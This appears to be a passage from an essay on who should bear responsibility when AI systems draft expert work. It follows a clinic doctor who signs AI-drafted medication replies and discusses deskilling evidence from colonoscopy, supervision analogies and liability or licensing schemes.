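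Better software won't necessarily solve the problem. In Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026), the futurologist Rocky Scopelliti imagines a lawyer whose AI system finds the cases, picks the strongest argument and writes the submission. She checks the citations, reviews the reasoning and approves the submission. She saves little time if she has to rebuild the whole analysis to verify it, but if she doesn't rebuild it, it is hard to say whose judgement the client has paid for. The engineers' rule about responsible charge suggests a partial answer. A lawyer who chose the argument herself and then had the AI write it up has exercised judgement.

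### What a signature can do

When Dr Rao signs, she promises to answer for the reply, much as a guarantor promises to repay a friend's loan. We hold guarantors to that promise even though they don't control whether the friend pays. Even Matthias agrees that someone who operates an ordinary machine as its manufacturer intended takes on responsibility for what it does.

This is a good argument for some kinds of responsibility. By signing, Dr Rao can take on a duty to explain the reply, to correct it and perhaps to pay for the harm. But signing can't make her careless if she took proper care, or give her control she didn't have. A guarantor can also refuse to sign. If Dr Rao would lose her job by refusing, her signature is weak evidence that she accepted responsibility freely.

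Naming the expert also helps the patient. She can ask Dr Rao why the clinic told her to take ibuprofen, and Dr Rao can look at the record, reconsider and admit a mistake. Scopelliti makes the same point about lawyers, who can defend a judgement or admit it was wrong. A patient who can only ask the chatbot again may get a different answer, and she can't tell which one the clinic endorses.

Having her name on the reply also gives Dr Rao a reason to check it, but this works only if she can check more carefully. If she has eight minutes for each draft, the thought of a complaint may stop her from skimming. It can only worry her if she has nine seconds, and she might then refuse to use the software at all, as Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to do.

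### How far an AI system resembles a junior

Professionals have long answered for work they didn't do themselves. A consultant approves a junior doctor's plan, and a partner signs a brief that an associate drafted. Neither repeats all the work. If this is fair, it may seem equally fair to hold Dr Rao responsible for an AI system's drafts.

One difference is that a supervisor can find errors by questioning a junior. If she asks whether the junior read the hospital letter, an honest junior who didn't will say so. An AI system will answer too, but its answer is also generated text and may not match what it did. The audit trail is more reliable because it lists the documents the system used, but Dr Rao has to think of checking it without a junior's hesitation to prompt her.

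A junior who gets ibuprofen wrong will probably remember it for the rest of her career. A drafting system will usually repeat an error Dr Rao has corrected until someone changes its instructions or retrains it. That change can then improve every later draft, which is much faster than teaching 20 juniors one by one. The supervisor's learning matters too. After a year, a consultant knows which junior is weak on doses. She can learn a drafting system's weaknesses the same way, but an update may suddenly make that knowledge out of date.

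A gap in a drafting system can also affect many more replies than the same gap in one junior's knowledge. Suppose that 20 juniors each answer 50 of the clinic's 1,000 daily messages, and that one patient in ten has a scanned letter. A junior who doesn't know where to find these letters puts about five replies a day at risk, and a colleague may well notice. The same gap in a drafting system puts 100 replies a day at risk, and there is no colleague working differently who might notice it. Once the clinic knows the cause, it can at least find the affected replies with a single search.

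AI drafting can also give the expert far more work to check. A junior who takes ten minutes over a letter writes 48 in an eight-hour day, so her supervisor never has more than 48 a day to check. A drafting system can produce a thousand for Dr Rao within minutes. The software doesn't limit how many she has to check, so the clinic has to set a limit.

Finally, a junior answers for her own work, as *Cassata v Macrina* shows. She can also refuse to send a letter she thinks is wrong. When software takes over her job, the patient loses a person who had her own reasons to be careful.

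The comparison therefore supports holding Dr Rao responsible for how she supervises. She should know where the system tends to go wrong, check those areas most carefully, and stop it when it gets worse. The comparison gives much less support for treating every wrong sentence as if she had written it.

### Whether experts keep the ability to check

All of this assumes that Dr Rao can recognise a wrong answer. She learned to do that by answering patients herself, but she may now spend most of her day approving drafts.

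The best-known evidence that such skills can fade is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

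| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

Doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients out of every 100 when they worked without AI, with a likely range of about two to ten. The odds of finding one were 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

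The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection rates were also low from the start compared with the American target of 35%. The fall occurred at all four centres but varied greatly between them, according to The Hospitalist. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, though these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change. Zhou wants prospective trials to confirm the finding.

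The doctors also probably didn't forget in three months what they had practised for decades. They may instead have changed how they look at the screen. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking growths for them. If they kept that habit on days without AI, they would miss more growths. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would do the same harm to patients examined in the meantime.

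A doctor who always has AI may do better overall, even if she gets worse on her own. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. So the fall doesn't show that the centres should have done without AI. This is less reassuring for a doctor who reviews drafts, because her job is to notice when the AI is wrong, and she needs her own judgement to do that.

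There is less evidence about people who are still training. Parikh and Lexa note that radiologists learn what normal looks like by reading many normal scans, and want to teach the next generation to do the same. If AI reads the easy scans, trainees lose that practice. Zhou also cites a preprint in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI, but this doesn't show that they would make worse doctors. In law, the worry about training rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Associates have traditionally learned by doing the research and first drafts that AI can now do, and a firm that stops giving them this work may have few partners in ten years who can supervise the software.

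Budzyń and Romańczyk advise doctors to track their own detection rates with and without AI. A clinic could do the same by hiding the draft for ten of Dr Rao's 300 medication messages each day until she has written her own reply. At the eye surgeons' pace of 52 seconds a message, this would take her about nine minutes. She would then see the draft and send whichever version was better, so that patients wouldn't get worse replies because of her practice. Over 20 working days the clinic would collect 200 of her unaided replies, and other doctors could judge whether her replies were getting worse. Trainees should probably write far more than ten a day.

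### Four ways to divide the responsibility

If responsibility should follow control, the expert often shouldn't bear all of it. The table applies four proposals to the ibuprofen case.

| Who answers | What they could have done to prevent the error | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Rao alone | Opened the letter, if she had time | Her insurer |
| The clinic | Given her more time, or kept these patients' messages away from the system | The clinic and its insurer |
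| The clinic and the supplier together | All of the above, and made the software read scanned letters or warn that it couldn't | Both, or a shared insurance fund |
| A licensed AI system | Nothing by itself, but the licensing body could have tested it on such patients first | The supplier or a compulsory insurance policy, because software has no money |

Holding Dr Rao alone responsible is simple, and the patient knows whom to ask. But it gives everybody else little reason to prevent errors. Suppose 30 medication replies a day go to patients with scanned letters, and a doctor needs a minute to read each letter. At $20 for eight minutes of a doctor's time, this costs the clinic $75 a day, or about $19,000 a year. If 100 clinics use the software, they spend about $1.9 million a year in total. The supplier might be able to solve the problem once for $200,000, but it may not do so if it never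 pays for the errors.

Making the clinic responsible would hold to account the people who choose the software and set the timetable. Lawton and colleagues think a negligence model based on the whole system might be better for both patients and doctors. Claims would then normally be about the clinic's own failings, and nobody would first have to find Dr Rao at fault. Doctors might check less carefully if the clinic always paid, but the risk of losing their licences would still give them a reason to take care, as long as regulators considered how much time they had.

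Doctors are split over whether software companies should share responsibility. In a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, cited by Parikh and Lexa, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Smith and Fotheringham, as described by Lawton and colleagues, propose that clinicians and software companies pay into a common insurance scheme. An injured patient could then collect without working out whether the doctor or the software was more to blame. The scheme would have to charge more for software that causes more harm, because under equal premiums a careless company would pay no more than a careful one.

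Licensing the AI system itself would be the biggest change. Haupt discusses whether software might need a licence or certificate when it does work that a person would have to prove they had the skill to do. Technology has often gone without one because a human was understood to be supervising it. Eric Bressman's response to Utah's pilot also leans towards licensing AI.

A licensing body could test a drafting system on thousands of difficult cases, which no clinic could afford to do alone. It could also suspend the system everywhere on the day it found a serious fault. But a supplier may replace its model within a month, whereas a doctor remains the same person after passing her exams. The licence would have to cover a particular version and a narrow task, such as renewing blood pressure tablets. Every clinic using the system would also lose it at once if it were suspended, so each would need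 a plan for answering patients without it.

The licensing body would have to decide how good the AI must be. Lawton and colleagues ask whether courts should compare an AI that acts as part of a clinical team with a reasonable clinician or with a reasonable AI system. A supplier that argued the clinician's standard was too demanding would be admitting that its software gives worse advice than a doctor, which would probably discourage hospitals from buying it.

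For a service like the clinic's, it is probably best if the patient claims from the clinic, and the clinic recovers a share from the supplier when the software was at fault. Only the clinic controls both which software it uses and how much time doctors have, and it can insure itself. Dr Rao should still face discipline for what she does with the time and information she has. Systems that answer patients without a doctor could also need a licence, because no doctor signs their advice.

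### Giving the expert a different job

Lawton and colleagues would also change what the AI gives the doctor. In their example, the usual system recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes. Their alternative would predict how each treatment might affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, and leave the doctor and patient to decide together. The doctor would still be liable for the decision, but she would understand it and have made it herself.

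For the ibuprofen question, the software could show Dr Rao the last kidney test, the hospital letter and the patient's other medicines, without suggesting an answer. She would then have the control and knowledge that blame requires. Lawton and colleagues haven't tested whether this would make patients safer, and there is some reason to doubt it, since the eye surgeons' answers were harmful more often when they wrote from scratch. But those surgeons had no summary of a patient's record in front of them. A clinic could try both designs on the same 200 past messages and have other doctors judge the replies without knowing which design produced them.
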